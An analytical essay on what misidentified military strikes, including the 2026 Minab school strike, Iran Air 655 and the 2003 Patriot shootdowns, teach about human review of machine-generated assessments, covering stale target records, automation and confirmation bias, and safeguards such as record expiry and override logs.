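# Lessons for human oversight of AI from investigations of misidentified military strikes

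## How a remote strike is decided and how a mistaken one is investigated

A remote strike is an attack with a missile, bomb or shell on something the attackers know mainly through sensors, screens and stored records. Misidentification occurs when the attackers hit people, vehicles or buildings that they had mistaken for something else. It is different from hitting the intended target and harming people nearby. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents that traced half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification.

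Before a remote strike, a person who can reject it reviews an assessment that came from elsewhere, often from a machine, and often has to do so in a hurry. Many plans for controlling AI systems rely on a reviewer in the same position. Military investigators have reconstructed how such reviewers went wrong, sometimes minute by minute. In some cases software made the misidentification, and in others people misread video or records that a machine had only delivered, so the lessons differ.

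### From sensor to weapon

Suppose an analyst studying satellite photographs concludes that an army keeps rockets in a warehouse outside a town. The analyst enters the warehouse in the target database, a list of sites and their recorded functions from which planners choose what to strike. When war comes, which may be years later, planners pull the record, specialists choose a weapon, lawyers review the case, a commander approves the strike and a crew fires. US doctrine organizes this work into a cycle of six phases, listed by the US Defense Department's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2021): objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, execution, and combat assessment, in which someone examines what the weapon did.

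Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that in the final stage of deliberate targeting, 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers go over the targets again and can send anything odd for a computer comparison of older and newer satellite images. Reviewers have little reason to request this comparison unless they notice something odd.

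Dynamic targeting deals with unplanned targets, usually within the current 24 hours. Suppose a drone is following a pickup truck. A screener, an image analyst who watches the video, reports what it shows to the crew. Software may add a machine-generated assessment, which is any label, score, alert or recommendation it produces from sensor readings or stored records. The strike cell, the team that watches the feeds and directs the attack, weighs all this against informants' tips and intercepted calls. The commander with authority to engage then decides whether to strike, perhaps a few minutes after the truck first stopped.

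A candidate target goes through up to two checks, vetting and validation, before it is approved. In vetting, analysts at agencies such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency judge how well the evidence supports the description of the target. Validation mostly takes that description as given and tests whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, although a later round also covers whether the target is accurately located. Validation is compulsory, but vetting is optional, and because it nominally takes ten days, commanders often skip it for dynamic targets and for some planned ones. A command in a hurry can therefore omit the check that most directly addresses misidentification. This fits poorly with the argument of *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian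 law, that a reasonable targeting decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind the intelligence.

A strike still requires positive identification when vetting is left out. The rules that US troops carried on cards in Iraq in 2003 described this as reasonable certainty that a target is a legitimate military one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) instead defines it by the methods used: visual recognition, electronic signals, friend-or-foe transponders and other physical measurements. The definition doesn't specify a percentage of certainty, and each regional command sets its own procedure. The policy of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has three requirements, but the Pentagon blacked them out before it released the inspector general's report.

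Positive identification is also the first of five questions in the official method for estimating harm to bystanders. The other four are whether protected people or objects lie within the area the weapon would affect, whether another weapon or method would spare them, how many civilians the attack would probably kill or injure, and whether that harm is excessive or calls for a higher commander's decision. All four depend on the first. If a record lists a clinic as a barracks, the patients are counted as soldiers, and even a careful estimate of civilian deaths will be far too low. The 2015 edition reworded the first question to make clear that identification is not primarily the estimator's job.

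The no-strike list contains protected sites that nobody may attack. Schools and hospitals are in its more sensitive category. Commands must compare it with their target lists whenever any of the lists changes, and must check every dynamic target against it. A school inside a military base should get its own outline and entry, and planners must assume it is still used as a school unless they confirm otherwise. Imagery used for a damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but according to a footnote, this rule doesn't set a standard for refreshing the database.

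The no-strike list and the target records share a source. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, analysts can begin a no-strike list by searching the Pentagon's central intelligence database for function codes, one of which covers nonmilitary schools. The search will miss a school that the database still lists under a military code. Other agencies can nominate missed sites, but the children's safety then depends on someone knowing about the school and reporting it.

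### What the Maven Smart System does

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks options for a person who formally decides. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme started in 2017 to find objects in drone video.

The Maven Smart System first merges data. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. The user can confirm the label, compare available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and send the order from the same screen. Officers used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Large language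 models, at first Anthropic's Claude, summarise documents and answer questions in ordinary English. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can also have the system list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes.

Targeting is now much faster and takes far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds.

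Sources disagree about whether the quality of review can be maintained at this pace. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but the exercise result it cites compares output and staffing, not mistakes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each package and that mistakes will follow, but he doesn't give a figure either. The strike rate cannot resolve this dispute, because planners had prepared many of the sites long before and many reviewers shared the work.

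Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites tend to come from lists that people have compiled over decades. Maven may therefore quickly rank and schedule a target that people identified years earlier.

### How reviewers go wrong

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and read evidence in favour of what one already believes. In the earlier example of the pickup, an informant has said that a militant commander drives one like it. When men load long bundles into the back, the analyst writes "rifles", though tent poles would look the same from that height. The analyst no longer sees anything the truck does as a sign of innocence. When it takes a back road, the analyst concludes that the driver is avoiding checkpoints, but if it had taken the main road, the analyst would have written that the driver was blending in with traffic.

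Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It has two forms. In the first, the operator acts on a wrong output. For example, the software labels the truck a rocket launcher with 91 percent confidence, and the operator approves the label without opening the image, which plainly shows an irrigation pipe. In the second, the operator misses something the software did not flag. For example, the software marks nobody near the truck, and the operator never scans the roadside, where two people are sitting under a tree.

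Time pressure can worsen both biases. Thinking of an innocent explanation and opening the raw image behind a label both take extra work, and they are easy to skip when the next item is waiting, because skipping them usually has no visible consequence. The biases can also reinforce each other, since the strike cell is least likely to recheck a label that matches what it expects. Experiments would have to establish how strong these effects are, but people with experience of targeting worry about them. Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article of people relying too much on machine outputs and cutting human review short. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies current practice can speed up that kind of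 error.

Put a machine and a reviewer together and there are three main ways to fail.

- **The machine is wrong and the human defers.** In 2003 the software of US Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq classified friendly jets as missiles, and the crews fired. A reviewer who compares the label with the raw readings has some chance of catching this.
- **The machine is right and the human misreads or overrides it.** The US Navy's investigators put the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 here: the ship's system had tracked a climbing aircraft, and the crew believed it was diving at them. Crootof treats the same case as automation bias, on the ground that the system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. The two readings call for different remedies, because more trust in the display would have helped in one and hurt in the other.
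- **Both rely on the same bad record.** The software repeats what the database holds, the reviewer looks it up in the same database, and the two agree. Press accounts of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 point this way. More care from the reviewer does little good here unless it leads to an independent check, meaning a second assessment that does not rely on the data or the conclusion of the first.

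Several of the best-documented strikes involved no machine-generated assessment of the target. People misread reasonably accurate camera images. These cases resemble the Navy's version of Iran Air 655 and are good evidence about confirmation bias, but they cannot show how far people defer to software.

### Who investigates

The command usually learns of a mistaken strike through an allegation, and first assesses whether the allegation is credible. If it decides the allegation is not credible, it normally does not pursue it further.

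The US military usually examines a credible report of a mistaken strike through an AR 15-6 investigation, named after an Army regulation. A commander appoints an officer, who interviews witnesses, collects video and logs, and writes findings and recommendations. The commander can accept, change or reject them. The investigation is meant to establish facts and is not a trial, although discipline may follow. The appointing commander is often in the same chain of command as the people who fired. The public sees the report if the military chooses to release it or a freedom-of-information request forces it to, generally with names and tactics removed.

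Inspectors general are further removed from the operation. The president nominates the Defense Department's, with Senate confirmation, and each armed service has its own. They can examine a single strike, as the Air Force's did after Kabul in 2021, or a whole system, as the Defense Department's did in a 2021 evaluation covering Central Command from 2015 to 2019. The evaluation found that the commands had followed procedure before strikes, citing their meetings, video conferences, briefings and policies. A command can follow such procedures and still target the wrong building. The evaluation also found that the commands' reporting on civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions.

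Britain used boards of inquiry, panels of officers convened by a senior commander, until service inquiries replaced them in 2008. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of one board's findings after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The Israeli military has a General Staff Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, which dates from the 2014 Gaza war. The chief of the general staff appoints its leader, a senior officer from outside the chain of command under examination. The team passes its findings to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. Usually only a short summary becomes public, if anything.

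The public record is thinnest for the cases most closely linked to AI. Anyone can read long investigation files on Uruzgan and Kunduz, where people made the misidentification, but no official report is available on the Gaza target lists. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation into Minab began in March 2026 and included interviews with service members. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In late November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them. Much of what outsiders know about the Gaza and Minab cases comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

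| Year | Case | Who or what produced the wrong identification | Report public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Iran Air 655, Persian Gulf | The ship's crew, by the Navy's account | Yes, with deletions |
| 2003 | Patriot batteries, Iraq | Software, which the crews followed | In summary |
| 2010 | Uruzgan, Afghanistan | People watching drone video | Yes, with deletions |
| 2015 | Kunduz hospital, Afghanistan | People who matched a description to the wrong building | Yes, with deletions |
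| 2021 | Kabul, Afghanistan | People watching drone video | In part |
| 2023–24 | Target lists, Gaza | Software that scored people, by press accounts that the Israeli military disputes | No official report |
| 2024 | Aid convoy, Gaza | People watching drone video | In summary |
| 2026 | Minab school, Iran | An outdated record, by press accounts; the part AI played is disputed | No |

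## Checking that the underlying data are current: the Minab school strike of 2026

A reviewer's first job is to check that the data behind an assessment are still true. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American forces attacked a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) in Minab, southern Iran, and hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a primary school next door. The school's building had been part of the base about ten years earlier, and the American record still listed it that way. Officers took their coordinates from that record.

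By most published accounts, people misidentified the building by recording it as military, apparently when it was, and failing to update the entry afterwards. The dispute over AI is mainly about what happened later, when software may have sped the outdated entry towards a strike before anyone checked it.

### The attack and the death toll

The attack came during morning lessons, between about 10:00 and 10:45, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security. Three strikes hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second strike hit that room. The weapon was the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen in advance, so its precision does not protect a building whose coordinates were chosen by mistake.

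The reported death tolls differ, and all the main ones come from Iranian sources. AFP's reporters could not reach the site to verify any figure (*What we know about the strike on an Iran school*, 2026). The most detailed count comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who gave a final total of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Seventy-three of the pupils were boys, although news reports usually call the site a girls' school.

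Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people had died, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. DeCamp adds that Bloomberg put the number of children at 123. Twenty-five Democratic senators cited reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in all in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (U.S. Senate, 2026). Those two figures seem to combine the prosecutor's number of children with the ambassador's total.

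### What satellite pictures show

The strongest evidence about the site is commercial satellite imagery, because outsiders can buy the pictures and check one another's readings. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes a 2013 picture in which the base and the future school form a single compound. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. The Washington Post (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play area in Google Earth imagery from as early as 2017. Walls also went up in 2022 around what is now a medical clinic.

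The New York Times (2026) found other changes that were visible from above. The watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances, and someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and the walls blue and pink. Officials told the newspaper that the building had not always been a school, but that they did not know exactly when it became one. The pictures are therefore firmer evidence of when the building was separated from the base than of when it became a school.

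The last published picture from before the war dates from 1 December 2025. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) points out people in front of the school and paintwork newer than in September 2024. It also shows that the IRGC had added gates, extended walls and put up two probable guard posts on its own side of the wall. This work could have misled a reviewer who asked whether the site as a whole was still an active base. The reviewer would have correctly answered yes, and could then have left every building's label unchanged.

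The December picture was 89 days old when the missiles struck, one day under the Pentagon's 90-day limit for imagery used in damage estimates. Outsiders don't know which pictures the planners used. But a planner could have met the limit with the December picture and still used a label that was about ten years out of date.

The check also did not require secret sources. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents how visible the school was online, and Albergotti notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings. Within days of the attack, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial satellite images to suggest that outdated targeting information might be the cause.

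### How a correction failed to reach the target database

The public's knowledge of what happened inside the military comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. In March, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed the building to Central Command with a "target coding" that marked it as military. Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates. They were responsible for checking what the agency sent them, and intelligence officers were supposed to update old data with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The sources could not explain why nobody had updated the data, or say whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information. They said the agency had historically given Iran's navy lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

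According to later reporting, an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, and wrote this down. The note went into a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database, according to press accounts summarised in the senators' letter. Reviewers looked at the site several more times in later years, but the database entry did not change. In a separate letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) described the school as having been repeatedly "revalidated" as a legitimate military target, and asked what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern.

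The senators took the story of the 2019 note from the press, so their letters don't confirm it. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address the flaws the reporters described when they asked for a response. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says a spokesperson pointed only to the thorough work of the agency's analysts. The agency runs both the older database, MIDB, and its replacement, MARS, and the move to MARS was behind schedule.

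In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a blogger who writes as dolos offers a guess about how a school could pass several reviews. In this account, the whole compound probably had one catalogue number, and planners probably put an aimpoint on the building before it was a school, as part of a contingency plan for war with Iran. The plan then went unused, but officers reviewed it at routine conferences and whenever there was a crisis. This is speculation, but it would explain how the reviews missed the school, since officers could confirm that the navy base still belonged in the plan without rechecking what each building was for.

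The same kind of error occurred in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that a building in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike on it killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. A long chain of offices can make this problem worse, since each office has some reason to believe that an earlier one did the checking.

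### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

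The New Arab adds that analysts could not update everything before the attack began. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) also reports that the commanders did not want to delay their target lists significantly. The 25 senators were unpersuaded and pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. They have a good case for a fixed site that had been in the records for years, although weeks may still be too short to recheck a very long list.

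Nobody has published how many warnings there were or whether the Minab entry had one, and it is unclear whether commanders dismissed them one at a time or approved a whole list at once. These facts would help to judge the commanders. Ignoring a few dozen warnings would be much worse than ignoring the same alert on thousands of entries, because an alert that common would have given commanders little information about the school.

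The US government has conceded little on the record. In March Hegseth promised a thorough investigation, and President Trump blamed Iran. In July Trump said that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted that any report could be conclusive. An unnamed US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps. Cooper promised in May to publish the findings, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), but they remain unpublished.

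In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building, not hit it by accident while attacking the base, and had been reckless in failing to verify its current use thoroughly. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The mission's finding is compatible with a misidentification, because someone can aim deliberately at a building while being wrong about what it is. It also means that "outdated data" doesn't settle the question of blame. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the same point in rejecting the idea of "a blameless mistake".

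### The dispute over AI's part

In the first weeks, most informed sources said AI was probably not to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts had missed changes in the imagery and had overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and data-crunching programs, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, since software can compare far more pictures and web pages than people can.

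Central Command has acknowledged that it used AI tools in the campaign and maintains that humans made the decisions. This is compatible with the sources' account, but it is little evidence of how well those humans reviewed what they approved, because a person who presses "approve" has made a decision even if they looked at nothing else first.

Critics put more weight on the targeting software. Klare cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. The Decoder's headline paired the military's use of AI to pick thousands of targets with its failure to catch a note that one of them was a school. In October, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. According to DeCamp's summary of that report, the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI had all contributed to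 the strike.

The October report deserves more weight than the early denials because it describes the results of a nearly complete investigation, while the denials date from the investigation's first weeks. But the report is second-hand, and "overreliance on AI" could describe several failures. Maven may have selected the building from the old records, ranked it high on the list, or displayed it in a way that made people assume somebody had checked it. A language model may also have summarised old documents without their dates. A machine would have helped choose the school as a target only in the first case, and even then the wrong label would have come from people.

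Records inside the system could probably show how large a part the software played in choosing the building. If the building appears as an aimpoint in a war plan older than Maven, people chose it. If it first appears in a list Maven generated for this campaign, the software played a larger part. The time between when the building appeared on a reviewer's screen and the approval would also show how much checking was possible.

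Figures on Maven's accuracy don't help much here, because they measure how well it recognises objects in images, and the label at Minab came from a stored record. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Even a perfect object detector would have made no difference at Minab unless someone had run it on a recent picture of the school and compared the result with the record.

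A language model can also make old information look current to a reviewer, for example by writing a summary today from an entry last corrected in 2013. Nobody has shown that this happened at Minab, but each statement in a summary should still carry the date of the evidence behind it, because this remedy is simple to adopt.

### Why another approval from the same record adds nothing

Several people may have approved the Minab target, and all of them may have done their jobs as required. The lawyers, the validators and the officer who compared the target with the no-strike list could all have relied on the same wrong function code, as could anyone who checked Maven's output against the database.

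Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, and 20 of them have become schools, clinics or homes since someone last updated their records. If a reviewer checks only that each label on the screen matches the database, all 1,000 will match and all 20 mistakes will get through. Additional reviewers doing the same check would miss the same 20.

Now suppose that one reviewer examines a recent picture of each site before seeing its label and catches 80 percent of the 20 mistakes, leaving four. Another reviewer searches maps, websites and business directories and also catches 80 percent. If the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, the expected number of remaining mistakes is 20 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8, far fewer than ten reviewers would leave if they all relied on the same record.

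Multiplying the failure rates works only if the failures are unrelated. Both methods might miss a new school with no playground, sign or website. The second reviewer also has to work without knowing the first one's answer, or confirmation bias will return. At Minab, though, there was plenty of evidence of the school for either method to find.

### Making an old record stop a strike

The first improvement is to show reviewers the source of each label and the date of the latest evidence about what the building is for. A "last reviewed" date would be dangerous, because reviewers looked at Minab several times after 2019 and the field could have shown a recent year beside a label from about 2013. Attaching a new photograph to the file could mislead in the same way. Analysts would have to do a huge amount of clerical work to trace the evidence behind each entry, and would often have to write "unknown".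 Age is also only a rough guide to accuracy, since an eight-year-old picture of a missile silo is probably still right, while an office block could have a new tenant in a month.

For this reason, records should expire at different rates, with those for ordinary buildings or anything close to civilians expiring soonest. Once a record has expired, the system should block approval until someone adds new evidence of the building's use. If new evidence were not required, an officer under pressure could renew hundreds of records with a click. The Minab alerts evidently did not block approval, because commanders could carry on without rechecking.

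While approval is blocked pending a recheck, the enemy may fire missiles from the site, and a commander who has to cut the opening list may lose the advantage of surprise. Analysts can do most of the rechecking of fixed sites before the war, when they have months or years to work through the list. If they still can't finish in time, the commander has to attack fewer sites at first, find more analysts or openly accept the risk. To shorten the wait, the military could automatically run the computer comparison of old and new pictures on every fixed target, without anyone having to suspect a problem first.

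Blocking every old record would also produce many false alarms, because probably only a small share of the buildings have changed use. Suppose 1,500 records have expired and 15 of the buildings have become civilian. If the system warns about all 1,500, only one warning in 100 is about a real mistake. A reviewer who has opened 60 files and found no mistakes will be tempted to stop opening them.

Suppose instead that the system blocks an expired record only if image comparison has found new walls or entrances, or an analyst has left a note. That might mean 100 records, including 12 of the 15 mistakes, so about one warning in eight would catch a real mistake. Reviewers would have much better reason to take each warning seriously, but three schools or clinics would go through with no warning. Moving the threshold to catch more mistakes would also produce more false warnings. Easier rechecks and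 better image comparison would reduce both problems. Minab had new walls, new entrances and a written note, so even the narrow rule should have blocked its record.

The note could only have helped if it had reached the database. When an analyst enters a correction in any tool, it should appear on the authoritative entry and suspend approval until a named person has resolved it. That person should then tell the analyst what they decided. Connecting the tools would cost money and could be awkward where they hold information at different levels of secrecy. Experts will also spend time on notes that turn out to be wrong.

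An adversary could exploit automatic corrections too. If a "school" pin on an online map were enough to remove a target, an army could protect its rocket depots by adding such pins. A correction or a public listing should therefore trigger a review in which a person decides whether to change the label. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have proposed a check of this kind since the strike, in which software would compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a human reviewer.

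Commanders will still need a way to override a block in an emergency. The system should then record who overrode it, when, what the warning was, what evidence they had looked at and why they went ahead. It should require a separate entry for each target, so that nobody can dismiss 500 warnings with one signature. If Central Command had kept such a log, investigators could have read the commander's own reason, written at the time, for bypassing the Minab warnings. The public account instead comes from what unnamed people told a reporter months later.

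Filling in the log takes time, and fear of blame may lead some officers to reject valid targets. Others will paste the same phrase into every box. A supervisor could still use this to see that officers were no longer reading the warnings, and find out whether the cause was the alerts, the workload or the officers themselves.

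## Comparing the machine's label with the raw readings: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot batteries

Even when the records are up to date, the label on a screen can conflict with the sensor readings behind it. The crew of the American warship that shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988 should have relied more on their system's data, while the Patriot crews who shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq should have relied less on their software's label.

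These were radar engagements, not drone strikes. The crews worked from symbols and numbers, without a picture of the aircraft, and had at most a few minutes to decide whether they were under attack.

### A signal from the wrong aircraft

The USS Vincennes, the US Navy cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once by radar. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed them. Fogarty could compare the crew's memories with the ship's magnetic tapes, which held the radar data and many of the operators' button presses, but not what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their own consoles.

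On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf. Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. It flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft just under four minutes before he decided to fire. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board.

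The misidentification began with a radio signal. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship sends a query and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, while Mode II is for military aircraft. The airliner replied with the Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit it. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II.

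The ship's identification supervisor queried the aircraft with a separate indicator, which picked up replies only from a chosen area. He selected the airliner as it left the runway. The marker on his screen followed it out to sea, but the listening area stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. During that time the indicator displayed Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the reply, and that the weather had carried the signal unusually far. He could not identify the aircraft.

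The supervisor looked for the flight in the airline schedule, but the flight was running late. He then announced an F-14. The tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the ship's commanders, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III response. That should have raised doubts about the identification, but no one changed it. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens in front of the captain.

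### What the system displayed and what people added

The tapes contradict Crootof's view that the combat system mislabelled the airliner. The ship's central tracking computer held only the civilian code for the airliner and no Mode II reply. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in his review that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. People supplied the F-14 label, which then appeared on the same screens as the machine's data.

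Equipment still contributed to the mistake, because the indicator showed a reply from the airport as if it came from the selected aircraft. The crew therefore gave too much weight to one device and neglected better data from another. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that, according to leaked findings, the operators were at fault and Aegis was not. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead uses the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as evidence that flaws in buying and developing military software contribute to accidents. Fogarty's findings support part of each view, because the radar data were accurate but the equipment's design made it easy to attach a false signal to the airliner and hard for the captain to notice the error.

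Track numbers were another source of confusion. Ships in the area shared their radar contacts over a data link and gave each contact a number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131. The Vincennes' system soon switched to 4131 as well. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up 4474 after that would have got the strike aircraft's height and speed instead of the airliner's.

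One operator did select 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the ship launched its missiles. Fogarty concluded that the link had never assigned the airliner's new number to two aircraft, and so had not mixed up their data. That finding doesn't rule out a person using the old number. The ship's report after the attack gave the target's speed as 445 knots, which is close to the distant aircraft's 448 and well above the airliner's 385. But the same report gave its height as 7,800 feet, and the operator who selected 4474 would have seen 11,900, so the match in speed could easily be a coincidence.

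### How a climb became a dive

One operator remembered the airliner descending 4,200 feet, from 12,000 feet when it was 25 nautical miles away to 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away. The tapes show it climbing 4,550 feet between those distances, from 8,400 to 12,950 feet. In radio warnings over about three minutes, the crew had themselves given the aircraft's height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and they called it a fighter in two of those warnings.

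In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator told the commanders that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have displayed a steady climb. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the same information on his console, but he passed on the report of a dive without checking it. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt the people who told him. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not display an aircraft's current altitude.

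Fogarty suggested two simple explanations for the false report. The coordinator may have read out only the distance, which was falling, and others may have taken it for the height. Or the coordinator may have swapped the two numbers when he looked at his console.

The other explanation came from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, whom Fogarty called in because the tapes and the testimony disagreed. Drawing on their work, he wrote that the coordinator had apparently distorted the information in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The report's term for this is "scenario fulfillment". The crew already had a scenario in mind, because intelligence officers had warned of an Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The Mode II signal seemed to confirm it. An attacking fighter might be expected to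 dive, and the crew came to believe this one was diving.

Scenario fulfillment is a severe form of confirmation bias, because expectation on the Vincennes seems to have changed what the crew read as well as how they interpreted it. Expectation also shaped what people saw on drone video before the 2021 Kabul strike.

The diagnosis is plausible but hard to prove. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and relied on the memories of people who had been through a battle and knew its outcome. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report, but Crowe noted that they may not have formed that belief independently. One insistent voice on a busy circuit could have persuaded the others without each of them misreading a number. Under either explanation, the captain's adviser could have caught the mistake by glancing at the altitude.

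The senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Crowe thought none of the errors was critical. Even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and a climbing aircraft at that height could still have attacked. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from his combat system.

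Crist and Fogarty have the better case. Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and he already believed it was an F-14, but he waited. He apparently wanted more evidence, and the report of a dive seemed to provide it. But the aircraft was also getting closer, so he might have fired without that report.

The crew's version of events resembled the first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor. Investigators could correct the record because the ship had saved the raw data as well as the crew's conclusions.

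### The Patriot's missile label

The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that the US Army used in 2003 mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry into the loss of a British jet.

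In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, it met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

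The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They got no response to their IFF query and launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

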